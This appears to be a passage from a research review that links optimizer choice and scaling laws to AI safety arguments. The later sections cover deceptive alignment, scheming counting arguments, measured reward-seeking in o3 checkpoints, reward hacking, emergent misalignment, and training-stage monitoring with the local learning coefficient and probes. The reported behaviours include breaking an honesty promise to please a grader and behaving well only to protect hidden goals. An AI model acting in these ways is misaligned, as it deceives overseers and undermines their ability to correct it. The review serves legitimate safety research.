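| Optimizer | ρ_N, OLMo | ρ_D, OLMo | ρ_N, Llama | ρ_D, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 | 2.08 | 1.02 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.99 | 0.95 | 1.73 |
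| Shampoo | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 0.95 | 2.57 | 0.98 | 1.75 |

The size factors stay close to 1, so switching from AdamW has a similar effect to adding data. On the OLMo models, Muon performs as if it had trained on about twice as many tokens. The data factors differ between the two families, which also used different datasets. When Volkova and colleagues used running time on their hardware instead of data, SOAP's factor fell to 1.44 because its updates take longer to compute.

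When fitted to models with fewer than a billion parameters, the shared law predicted the loss at 1.5 billion more accurately than the separate fits did. For every optimizer, its error was less than half that of the separate fit.

The shared law could predict better than its rivals even if the exponents actually differ between optimizers. It fits the runs less closely than the separate fit, with an error for Muon on the OLMo models of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. In the worked example it predicts a loss of 2.46 for Muon instead of 2.42, so it reproduces only about a third of the advantage over AdamW. The method also fixes the exponents in advance, so they can't be used to detect a difference between optimizers. Fitting ρ_D separately for small and large datasets would be a direct test, because ρ_D should not change if the data exponents are equal.

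The theory of Volkova and colleagues also leaves the question open. For a quadratic loss, they show that the part of the loss due to limited training falls as 1/k^ω after k steps of gradient descent and as 1/k^(ω+1) with an accelerated method, so here the optimizer does change the exponent. If ω is 1, doubling the number of steps halves this part of the loss with gradient descent and quarters it with the accelerated method. To reconcile this with the shared law, they assume that a further transformation connects the theoretical loss to the measured one, and choose its power so that the exponents match.

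*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gives more direct evidence, since it fits the exponents separately. The paper introduces MuonMD, a version of Muon that controls the length and direction of weight vectors separately. Fitting a power law without a floor gave an exponent of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and MuonMD. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as MuonMD. Rounding could hide a small difference between the exponents, since 0.048 and 0.052 would both round to 0.05 although they differ by 8%. Even equal loss exponents would be compatible with the differences in feature geometry that Jha and Reagen found.

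### Seven optimizers and the one-third law

Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, explain how optimizers could follow different training curves and still share an exponent. Their model is a single softmax layer. A fixed random matrix, the teacher, assigns random inputs to 128 classes, and a second matrix, the student, learns to reproduce these assignments from a fresh batch at every step.

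The student's loss has two parts. The radial part arises because the student's weights, and therefore its logits, are too small for confident predictions. The tangential part arises because the weights point in a slightly wrong direction. Over t training steps, the radial part shrinks as 1/t^α_r and the tangential part as 1/t^α_t. These exponents depend on the optimizer but not on the learning rate or batch size.

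For SGD, α_r is 0.35 and α_t is 0.33, so the total loss follows nearly a single power law. For Adam, they are 0.48 and 0.08, so the loss falls quickly at first and slowly later. Someone who kept Adam's learning rate fixed while increasing the data might conclude that Adam has a worse scaling exponent than SGD.

Tuning removes this difference. A higher learning rate η makes the weights grow faster, which reduces the radial part, but it also amplifies the noise that pushes the weights in wrong directions. For a dataset of size D and a fixed batch size, the two parts are roughly

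radial part ∝ (ηD)^(−α_r)

tangential part ∝ η^(2α_r) · D^(−α_t)

The best learning rate keeps them in a fixed proportion, which requires

η ∝ D^((α_t − α_r)/(3α_r))

tuned loss ∝ D^(−(2α_r + α_t)/3)

For Adam, this predicts that the best learning rate falls as D^(−0.28), close to the measured D^(−0.25). For SGD, it predicts that the best learning rate hardly changes with D, and the measured best rate did not change.

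The tuned loss falls as D^(−1/3) whenever the two exponents obey the sum rule

2α_r + α_t = 1

Lee and colleagues derive this rule by assigning each optimizer a number q, which measures how strongly it enlarges its updates as the weights grow and is 0 for SGD. Ignoring feedback between the two parts of the loss, they find that α_r = 1/(3 − q) and α_t = (1 − q)/(3 − q), so 2α_r + α_t = 1 regardless of q. An optimizer can therefore reduce one part faster only by reducing the other more slowly.

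The measured sums are 1.03 for SGD and 1.04 for Adam. Muon, SignGD (which uses only the sign of each gradient), and three optimizers intermediate between SGD and Adam also lie close to the line. The tuned data exponent was within 2.5% of one-third for six of the seven optimizers. SignGD reached one-third only when the researchers also tuned the batch size. Learning rate schedules with decay lowered the loss by 30% to 60% without changing the exponent much, as long as the peak learning rate stayed within 2.5 times the best constant rate.

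The agreement is impressive, but the model is much simpler than a transformer. It has one layer, no weight decay and no uncertainty in its labels, and it doesn't cover how loss depends on model size. Researchers have reported that the best learning rate for language models falls as D^(−0.32), faster than Adam's does in this model. The paper is also not an independent test of the one-third law, because Liu and Gore co-wrote it and use the law in their account of fixed exponents. According to the same theory, the exponent could exceed one-third if few examples lay close to the boundaries between classes, but it would still be the same for every optimizer.

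### Why preconditioning can change the exponent

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, reached the opposite conclusion in another simplified model, random-feature regression. In this model, the network's hidden layer is random and fixed, and training changes only the output weights. They measured how the loss fell as they widened the hidden layer from 200 to 5,000 features.

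Ramani and Jain varied the preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient before each update. Ordinary gradient descent has none. Natural gradient fully corrects for differences in the loss's curvature across directions, and the stand-ins for AdamW and Muon partially correct for them. The variance of the input data along its i-th direction is 1/i^(1+s), so a larger s concentrates more of the variance in a few directions. They consider s = 1 typical of language.

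| Method | Exponent at s = 0.25 | Exponent at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| AdamW stand-in | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Muon stand-in | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Natural gradient | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The reason is gradient descent's tendency to learn strong patterns first, which makes it slow along directions with little variance. As in the one-weight example for the edge of stability, each step multiplies the remaining error in a direction by 1 minus η times the curvature. At s = 1, the hundredth direction has one ten-thousandth of the variance of the first. If the curvatures have the same ratio, then with the step size in these experiments (1.5 divided by the largest curvature) the error after 2,000 steps is

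(1 − 1.5/10,000)^2000 = 0.74

of its initial value. The Muon stand-in reduces the ratio of curvatures from 10,000 to 100, its square root, and the error practically disappears:

(1 − 1.5/100)^2000 ≈ 10⁻¹³

A wider network can represent more of these weak directions, but gradient descent fails to learn many of them in the time available. Much of the extra width therefore goes unused, and the exponent falls. When the variance is spread more evenly, as at s = 0.25, preconditioning has less to correct.

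Some of this difference would vanish with longer training. Natural gradient solved the regression directly, while gradient descent stopped after 2,000 steps at every width. At s = 1 and 5,000 features, gradient descent's loss was still about 86% above the minimum for those features. With unlimited steps, both methods would reach the same solution and have the same exponent. Larger language models are also usually trained for longer, which gives the optimizer more time to learn the weak directions.

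Real networks can also change their features during training. Ramani and Jain suggest that large models may learn features that even out the curvature, leaving less for the optimizer to correct. Wen and colleagues saw Muon's advantage over AdamW shrink as language models got larger, whereas it would grow if the shift carried over unchanged. Ramani and Jain propose training models with each optimizer on ordinary text and on a version with a flatter spectrum. If they are right, Muon's advantage should be smaller on the flatter text.

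Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, analyze a similar model trained on each example only once. They find a separate effect from gradient noise. When it dominates, using only the sign of the gradient can give a steeper compute-optimal slope than SGD. Lee and colleagues found no such change in their softmax model, so the two kinds of model lead to different predictions about language models.

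### Does Muon's advantage shrink with scale?

The shrinking advantage that Wen and colleagues found could be a tuning effect. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, trained Llama-style models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 times over AdamW across these sizes when suitable rules were used to adjust hyperparameters to model size, but the speedup quickly vanished as models grew without those rules.

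Their learning rate rule extends μP (maximal update parameterization), which aims to make each update change a layer's output by a similar amount at every width. For a hidden matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, the learning rate η should scale as

η ∝ 1/n_in for Adam

η ∝ √(n_out/n_in) for Muon

Qiu and colleagues found that if every layer of a model becomes eight times wider, Adam's learning rate should fall eightfold, while Muon's should stay the same. Applying Adam's rule to Muon would therefore make its learning rate eight times too small. They also found that weight decay, when defined separately from the learning rate, should be inversely proportional to width for all the optimizers.

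Errors of this kind matter because loss changes slowly with compute. If loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute. A slightly wrong setting at the largest size could therefore cancel Muon's entire advantage.

A constant speedup again suggests that the optimizer changes the scaling law's coefficient rather than its exponent. If the amount of data grows in proportion to model size, going from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters takes about 54 times the compute. Over that range, a compute exponent 5% higher than AdamW's would have raised the speedup from 1.4 to about 1.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that inconsistent settings also explain the declining speedups in other studies, but the setups differ too much to be sure. The same concern applies to the results of Volkova and colleagues, who retuned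 the learning rate at each size but kept the other settings that had worked best at 50 million parameters.

### Momentum with a growing memory

Both averages in AdamW have a fixed memory, however long training lasts. With β₁ = 0.9, the average gradient covers roughly the last ten steps. With small, noisy batches, the underlying gradient hardly changes over ten steps, so this kind of momentum may do little more than raise the learning rate. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) proves that, in a random-feature model, making the momentum settings depend on model size can improve the scaling exponent over SGD. In simulations of the same model, Adam appeared to have the same exponent as SGD.

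Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, applied this idea to language models. Their optimizer, ADANA, changes both of AdamW's constants at each step t:

β₁ = β₂ = 1 − 8/(8 + t)

The averages then cover about 100 steps at step 800 and 10,000 steps at step 80,000, so they always cover about an eighth of the training so far. Ferbach and colleagues call this logarithmic time because the span covered has a constant length when plotted against the logarithm of t.

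A long memory also accumulates noise. In Nesterov acceleration, an established method with a growing memory, the influence of the average gradient m increases in proportion to t, which made training unstable. ADANA adds the current gradient g and slows this growth:

w ← w − η(g + (1 + t)^(1−κ) · m)/(√v + ε) − weight decay

With κ = 0.85, the factor on m reaches only about 5 at step 80,000. The weight decay also shrinks over training, roughly as 1/t.

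Ferbach and colleagues trained models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. ADANA did better than AdamW at every size, and its advantage grew with scale. At the largest sizes, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Part of this gain comes from the weight decay schedule, which on its own improved AdamW by about 10%.

If the advantage reflects a better exponent, the change is small. Compute increased about 3,300-fold over this range. Since ADANA was already ahead at the smallest size, its compute multiplier rose by at most a factor of 1.4, which a 4% increase in the exponent would explain. The result also depends on κ. The advantage grew with model size at κ = 0.85 but shrank at κ = 0.75, so a poor choice of κ would have reversed the conclusion about scaling.

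Such a change would fit the one-third law only if it came from model size rather than data. None of the seven optimizers Lee and colleagues used has a growing memory, so running ADANA in their softmax model would test this with little compute.

Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank with scale in these experiments, but Ferbach and colleagues say they did not investigate Muon deeply. They also used batches of only 65,536 tokens, which may have put Muon at a disadvantage. In a test with batches eight times larger, ADANA's advantage still grew with scale and eventually exceeded Muon's. But the smallest model in that test trained for only 1,743 steps, and ADANA did badly at that size. A poor result for the smallest model makes an advantage appear to grow faster with scale, much as the long warmup made small models look inefficient in Kaplan and colleagues' work.

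## What becomes of safety arguments about which model training produces?

Two models can reach the same loss and earn the same reward, yet behave differently in situations that training never covered. AI safety researchers have made several arguments to predict which of them training will produce. Ablations give only weak evidence about some premises of these arguments, because they measure skills, internal features and loss rather than goals. Reinforcement learning experiments give more direct evidence, but they cover few models and their results conflict.

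### Deceptive alignment

The best known of these arguments concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves some other aim. Such a model might expect good behavior to keep training from changing it, and plan to pursue its own aim later. Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning.

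During training, a deceptive model and an aligned one act alike, so they receive the same reward. Which one training produces then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For example, researchers might train a network to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. The network could use either color or shape, but swapping the colors shows that it learned to use color.

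Hubinger assumes that training is varied and difficult enough that no model can do well without understanding exactly what the developers want. He compares three kinds of model that have this understanding. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal as its own. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well to protect it.

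Since researchers know little about the inductive bias of real training, he analyzes two extremes of path dependence, the degree to which small changes in training alter how the final model generalizes.

### If the path matters

If path dependence is high, the final model depends on what it learned first and on which changes brought the largest gains during training. Hubinger then argues in four steps.

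1. Early in training, the model relies on proxies, goals that merely tend to go along with the intended one. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always there.
2. Better proxies and better knowledge of the world both bring diminishing returns, so gradient descent improves them together. The model therefore learns how its training works while its proxies are still flawed. Internal alignment would require nearly perfect proxies first, so it is unlikely.
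3. The model now knows more about the intended goal than it uses. Gradient descent can fix this by building a pointer to the goal, but the pointer needs many small corrections. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a pointer to its mother, and it is sometimes wrong. Alternatively, gradient descent can make the proxies long-term. A model that wants coins far into the future can work out for itself that it should please its developers for now, so one short change brings the whole gain.
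4. From then on, the model performs equally well whatever its long-term goal is, so training no longer corrects that goal.

The third step is the least secure, because it assumes that making a goal longer-term takes only a small change to the weights, and no experiment supports this. The second step is a claim about the order in which a model learns things. Studies of that order have measured when models learn skills such as copying and translation, but not when they come to understand their own training.

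### If the path does not matter

With low path dependence, every run ends at much the same solution, and general properties such as simplicity determine which one. Hubinger pictures a model as knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. Every good model needs the first two, so models differ only in the length of their objective. An internally aligned model has to contain the developers' whole goal, and a corrigibly aligned one needs a reliable pointer to it. A deceptive model needs only some long-term goal, which can be very simple. The deceptive objective does not get longer as the developers' goal becomes more complex, so at some point it becomes the simplest of the three.

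A common way to formalize a preference for simplicity is to give a weight of 2^(−k) to a solution that takes k bits to describe. If the simplest long-term goal took 20 bits and the simplest reliable pointer took 30, deception would have 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight as the pointer. Hubinger does not know the real gap, but he thinks developers could overcome 10 bits fairly easily, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

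A bias toward speed favors the aligned models, because a deceptive one has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should behave well. Hubinger expects this to help little, partly because of a translation experiment in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data generalized worst. But a network with fewer weights is also simpler in one sense, so the experiment does not clearly separate speed from simplicity.

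He concludes that deception is the likely default in both cases, but the practical implications differ. If path dependence is high, developers can learn something about the final model by inspecting a half-trained one, and an early correction may last. But two laboratories with similar recipes could produce models that generalize differently, so a safety result from one might not hold at the other. If path dependence is low, their models will be alike, but later training could erase an early correction.

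Several measurements would help to tell the two cases apart:

- how much models differ between seeds, or after small changes to the recipe;
- whether the differences fall into distinct clusters;
- whether a half-trained model predicts the final one;
- whether early interventions and early circuits last.

The answers may not all support the same conclusion. As Hubinger notes, a run could be predictable both from its own early stages and from other runs.

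### Counting possible goals

Hubinger first approximates simplicity by counting. Only one goal exactly matches the developers' goal, several pointers lead to it, and very many long-term goals would motivate deception. Joe Carlsmith makes a more cautious version of this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Since many different goals would lead a model to scheme, he gives scheming substantial weight unless there is a specific reason to think training avoids it. He expects any advantage schemers have in simplicity to be small.

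Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalize. Yet networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, for example, regularly find the one correct way, out of 97^5645, to fill in the other 5,645 entries.

This refutes a counting argument that gives every possible set of answers equal weight. It is weaker against the simplicity argument, because the rule for addition is far shorter than a table of arbitrary answers, so a preference for short descriptions would also favor the rule. The dispute then depends on how training weights its solutions. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model has a separate part that stores its goal and could hold any goal. Hubinger uses the three-part model only as a convenient simplification and expects real models to be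 messier.

### Which optimizer's bias?

These arguments are about which models gradient descent tends to produce, but developers train nearly all large language models with AdamW or Muon. In the high path dependence case, gradient descent takes the steepest path, and a short change to the model is favored over a long one. Both "steep" and "short" depend on how one measures the size of a change. For gradient descent the relevant size is ordinary length, and for Muon it is the largest singular value of the update. Suppose one change to a weight matrix has a size of 1 along each of 100 perpendicular directions, and another has a size of 10 along a single direction. Both have an ordinary length of 10, but by Muon's measure the second is ten times as long as the first. Whether extending a goal in time is a short change may therefore depend on the optimizer.

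In the low path dependence case, the argument about deception depends on whether the optimizer favors simplicity, meaning goals with short descriptions. In linear networks, gradient descent passes through simple solutions that an idealized Muon skips, but "simple" there means using few patterns. An optimizer that favors solutions with few patterns does not necessarily favor goals with short descriptions.

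### What the ablations add

In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that training has low path dependence. One of his reasons was grokking, since networks seemed to reach the exact algorithm however training began. Later work found that changing the attention mechanism can lead to a different algorithm for the same task. Even without that finding, grokking would provide little evidence about how goals generalize to new situations, because the addition table covers every possible input. Two networks that answer all of it correctly have no other inputs on which to disagree.

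The shared coarse order of learning is evidence for low path dependence, while the differences between the solutions that AdamW and Muon reach are evidence for high path dependence. Changes in which heads make up the induction circuit can support either view. If different seeds use different heads for the same job, small changes affect the outcome, which suggests high path dependence. But when heads leave the circuit during a run, the early structure has not lasted, which suggests low path dependence and makes inspecting a half-trained model less useful.

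None of this evidence concerns goals. The studies of learning order measure what a model can do, and most of the optimizer studies measure the geometry of its weights and features. By assumption, a deceptive model and an aligned one would have the same skills and behave differently only in situations outside training. Most of the ablations also used models that were trained only to predict text. Hubinger himself guessed that this pretraining would not produce deception, because prediction is a simple objective. He was more concerned about later training on complex goals such as human approval.

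### When behavior shapes the training data

In pretraining, the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's behavior therefore affects what it learns from next. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that a reward can only act on behavior the model has tried.

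*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example. Zhong trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model for 600 steps and let it choose the reward for its own answers. He tried two wordings of the question asking for the reward, with 30 runs each. All the runs started from the same model and saw the same prompts in the same order, but ended up very different. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen. Afterwards, the trained models' answers ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

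This is high path dependence, but an ordinary grader would not change as the model changes. A fixed reward can push different runs towards the same behavior, at least where it distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model about the grader. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by unintended means. A boat that spins in circles to collect points in a racing game is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of a grader. A coding model that avoids cheating only because the grader would probably catch it is seeking reward without hacking it.

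As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model looks the same as an aligned one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. If R₁ is how often the first copy used the style that its grader preferred, and R₂ is how often the second copy used that same style, the gap is

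Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. The documents had to cover both parties, because models that read about only one party's preference tended to infer that other parties shared it. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

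They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader grew during the run, while comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little. In another test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise it had made to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

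| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewards task completion, so that belief had little effect. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made the model much more honest. In separate tests, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so the growing sensitivity to what graders reward was not obvious from their written reasoning.

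Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained on reward hacking. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results support part of the second step in the argument for high path dependence, since the models had learned about the process that trained them and acted on what they learned. They are less direct evidence of deceptive alignment, because the method cannot distinguish a model that seeks reward as a means to some later aim, which would be deceptive alignment, from one that seeks reward for its own sake. Hubinger had thought it unlikely that a model would care about the reward signal itself, because that signal is complex to specify. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favor about equally.

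It is also unclear how general the effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce a measurable increase in reward-seeking. Because the two models come from different developers and were trained with different recipes, we can't tell from this result which ingredient matters.

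### Why varied training could favor reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to let researchers test arguments about these pressures by measurement. One such argument is the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

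A formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to explain why this might happen. The developers of Beam wanted to predict how behaviors would change during reinforcement learning from the model they had before it. For each batch, they used

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is how common a behavior is, Ā is its average advantage in reward, and κη is a constant for the whole training recipe. The left side can be read as how strongly a batch pushes the model towards the behavior. A behavior that appears in 10% of answers with an advantage of 0.2 gets the same push as one that appears in 1% of answers with an advantage of 2. The developers compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs. Predictions based on both prevalence and advantage were better than those based on the starting model's behavior alone.

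Suppose training is divided equally among 100 environments. A habit that helps in only one of them is reinforced by 1% of the batches, while a strategy that helps in all of them is reinforced by every batch. If their advantages are equal, the general strategy can start out 100 times rarer than each habit and still get the same total reinforcement at first. With 1,000 environments, it could be 1,000 times rarer.

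The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows a similar relation. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate, and this threshold is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that this holds only if what the model learns in one environment transfers to the others. If a model learns to think about graders separately in each environment, variety gives reward-seeking no advantage.

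The starting point of reinforcement learning matters too, because a behavior that is already common gets more chances to earn reward and so becomes more common. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer effect. This path dependence means that training before reinforcement learning can affect which motivation the model ends up with.

A trait can even spread without earning any reward itself. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this. In its simplest form,

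change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)/(average of w)

where z is a trait, w is reproductive success, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. If 20% of a population has a trait and leaves 10% more offspring than the rest, the trait's share rises to 21.6%, whether or not the trait caused the difference. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In a small artificial model whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions, a trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer.

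In Beam's formula, the optimizer affects only the constant κη. If that is right, changing the optimizer would change how fast behaviors spread but not which of them gains most. This might not hold for Muon, because its idealized version takes equal steps for strong and weak patterns. Rare behaviors could then grow faster, relative to common ones, than the formula predicts.

### Does emergent misalignment depend on the recipe?

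Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can begin to behave badly in unrelated settings, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model did not become broadly misaligned when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class.

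The basic effect has survived several other changes. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that it occurred in three model families, at sizes down to 0.5 billion parameters. It appeared whether they trained all the weights or only a minimal low-rank addition to them. They also saw a phase change, in which the direction of the learned addition rotated abruptly. Those comparisons varied the model and the fine-tuning method, so they don't show whether the change would be as abrupt under Muon or with a mixture of good and bad data.

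Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training on reward hacking increased misbehavior on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behavior, partly prevented this. As with the security class, what a model learns from the same outputs can depend on what the surrounding text implies about them.

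## What becomes of safety plans that monitor or forecast training?

Safety plans that monitor or forecast training work best when developers re-measure the regularities they rely on after changing the recipe. Probes that detect harmful requests often keep working on models trained from the same base, and forecasts refitted to a new architecture can be accurate. Results carried over from one recipe to another are less reliable. No published work appears to have tested whether the leading method for detecting stages of training works on a language model trained with the Muon optimizer.

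### Watching for phase changes

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a network during training. Timaeus, a research organization in this area, started from the idea that phase transitions are the basic units of this process, but listed whether structure forms in them as one of its main uncertainties. If dangerous abilities or goals form in distinct stages, developers could find the boundaries between stages and inspect the model there.

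For this they need a signal that works without knowing in advance what is forming. The main candidate is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where λ is the LLC and c is a constant. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the low-loss weights run from −√ε to √ε, so V is 2√ε and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low LLC therefore means that the solution is degenerate: many changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same. Researchers also treat the LLC as a measure of complexity, since a degenerate solution makes less use of the available weights.

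To estimate the LLC, researchers let the weights drift randomly around their trained values and measure how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = nβ · (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

Here n is the number of samples and β controls how strongly the drift favors low loss.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They placed stage boundaries where the LLC curve briefly flattened, then looked for what had changed in each stage.

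| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which tokens follow one another |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began to use word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Other seeds gave similar divisions. A second transformer, trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in its context, is an example of why such a signal could be useful for safety. In its third and fourth stages, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Timaeus stresses that the LLC can reveal stage boundaries that the loss does not.

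Finding a boundary between stages does not reveal what changed in the model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the main changes in the language model's fifth stage as undetermined. Some changes may also have no boundary of their own. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns had measurably changed. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to appear as stage boundaries in the LLC curve. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) gives a finer view by estimating the LLC for individual components and following attention heads as they specialize.

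In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) also estimated the LLC of larger models, using checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress. This is a useful independent check on the estimates, because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer.

### How data and optimizers affect the signal

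Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain why a model might pass through stages and how the training data could affect them. They argue that most alignment methods shape a model indirectly, through its data, and that developers need to understand how data produces the internal structures that determine generalization. Suppose a network could learn either a simple shortcut or a complex solution with a slightly lower loss. If Δλ is the difference in LLC and Δℓ the difference in loss, Bayesian inference on n examples favors the shortcut as long as

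n/ln n < Δλ/Δℓ

With Δλ = 100 and Δℓ = 0.01, the preference switches from the shortcut to the intended solution at about 117,000 examples. If half as many examples distinguished the two solutions, Δℓ would fall to about 0.005, and the switch would occur at about 250,000 examples. Training data that uniquely specifies the intended behavior could therefore still produce a simpler, misaligned model.

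This result describes Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD may not find the solution that Bayesian inference favors. They cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers first approached a simple solution that generalized and then moved to a more complex one that memorized, much as the theory predicts. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model's actions change the data it trains on.

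The LLC depends heavily on the optimizer. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) estimated it for one-block transformers that had all learned addition modulo 113 almost perfectly. The feed-forward block's median LLC was 756 with SGD, 23 with AdamW and 17 with Muon. Part of this gap may come from weight decay, which the SGD runs did not use. With matched settings, AdamW's LLC was 55 for the feed-forward block and close to SGD's for the attention block (634 compared with 624). A developer therefore can't carry over an alarm threshold from one optimizer to another.

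The estimator can also fail. Shirodkar tuned the sampling for each checkpoint in a separate set of 18 from deeper networks, but still got no usable estimate for seven of them. Five of those seven came from networks trained with Muon.

*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) found a similar dependence in small image classifiers. Natural gradient descent gave a higher LLC than SGD, and the LLC often rose after a switch from SGD to natural gradient descent partway through training. Changing the optimizer during a run could therefore look like a new stage of development.

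These comparisons concern the size of the LLC, not whether its plateaus line up with new abilities. Hoogland and colleagues say that transformers trained with other algorithms or data may develop differently. This kind of monitoring relies on important changes happening at separate times and being large enough to affect the LLC. The idealized Muon in *To Use or not to Use Muon* strengthens all the patterns in a linear network at once, so a similar optimizer might blur the stages in a language model even if the same abilities formed. Some induction heads also lose that role to other heads after they form, so a monitor would have to keep checking a circuit it had already found.

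### Reusing probes on a new model

Safety researchers also hope to apply what they learn from a small or public model to a new one. This works only if the new model represents the relevant information in a compatible way.

The best evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to recognize harmful requests. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The direction that separated unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the probability of scoring a random unsafe request above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

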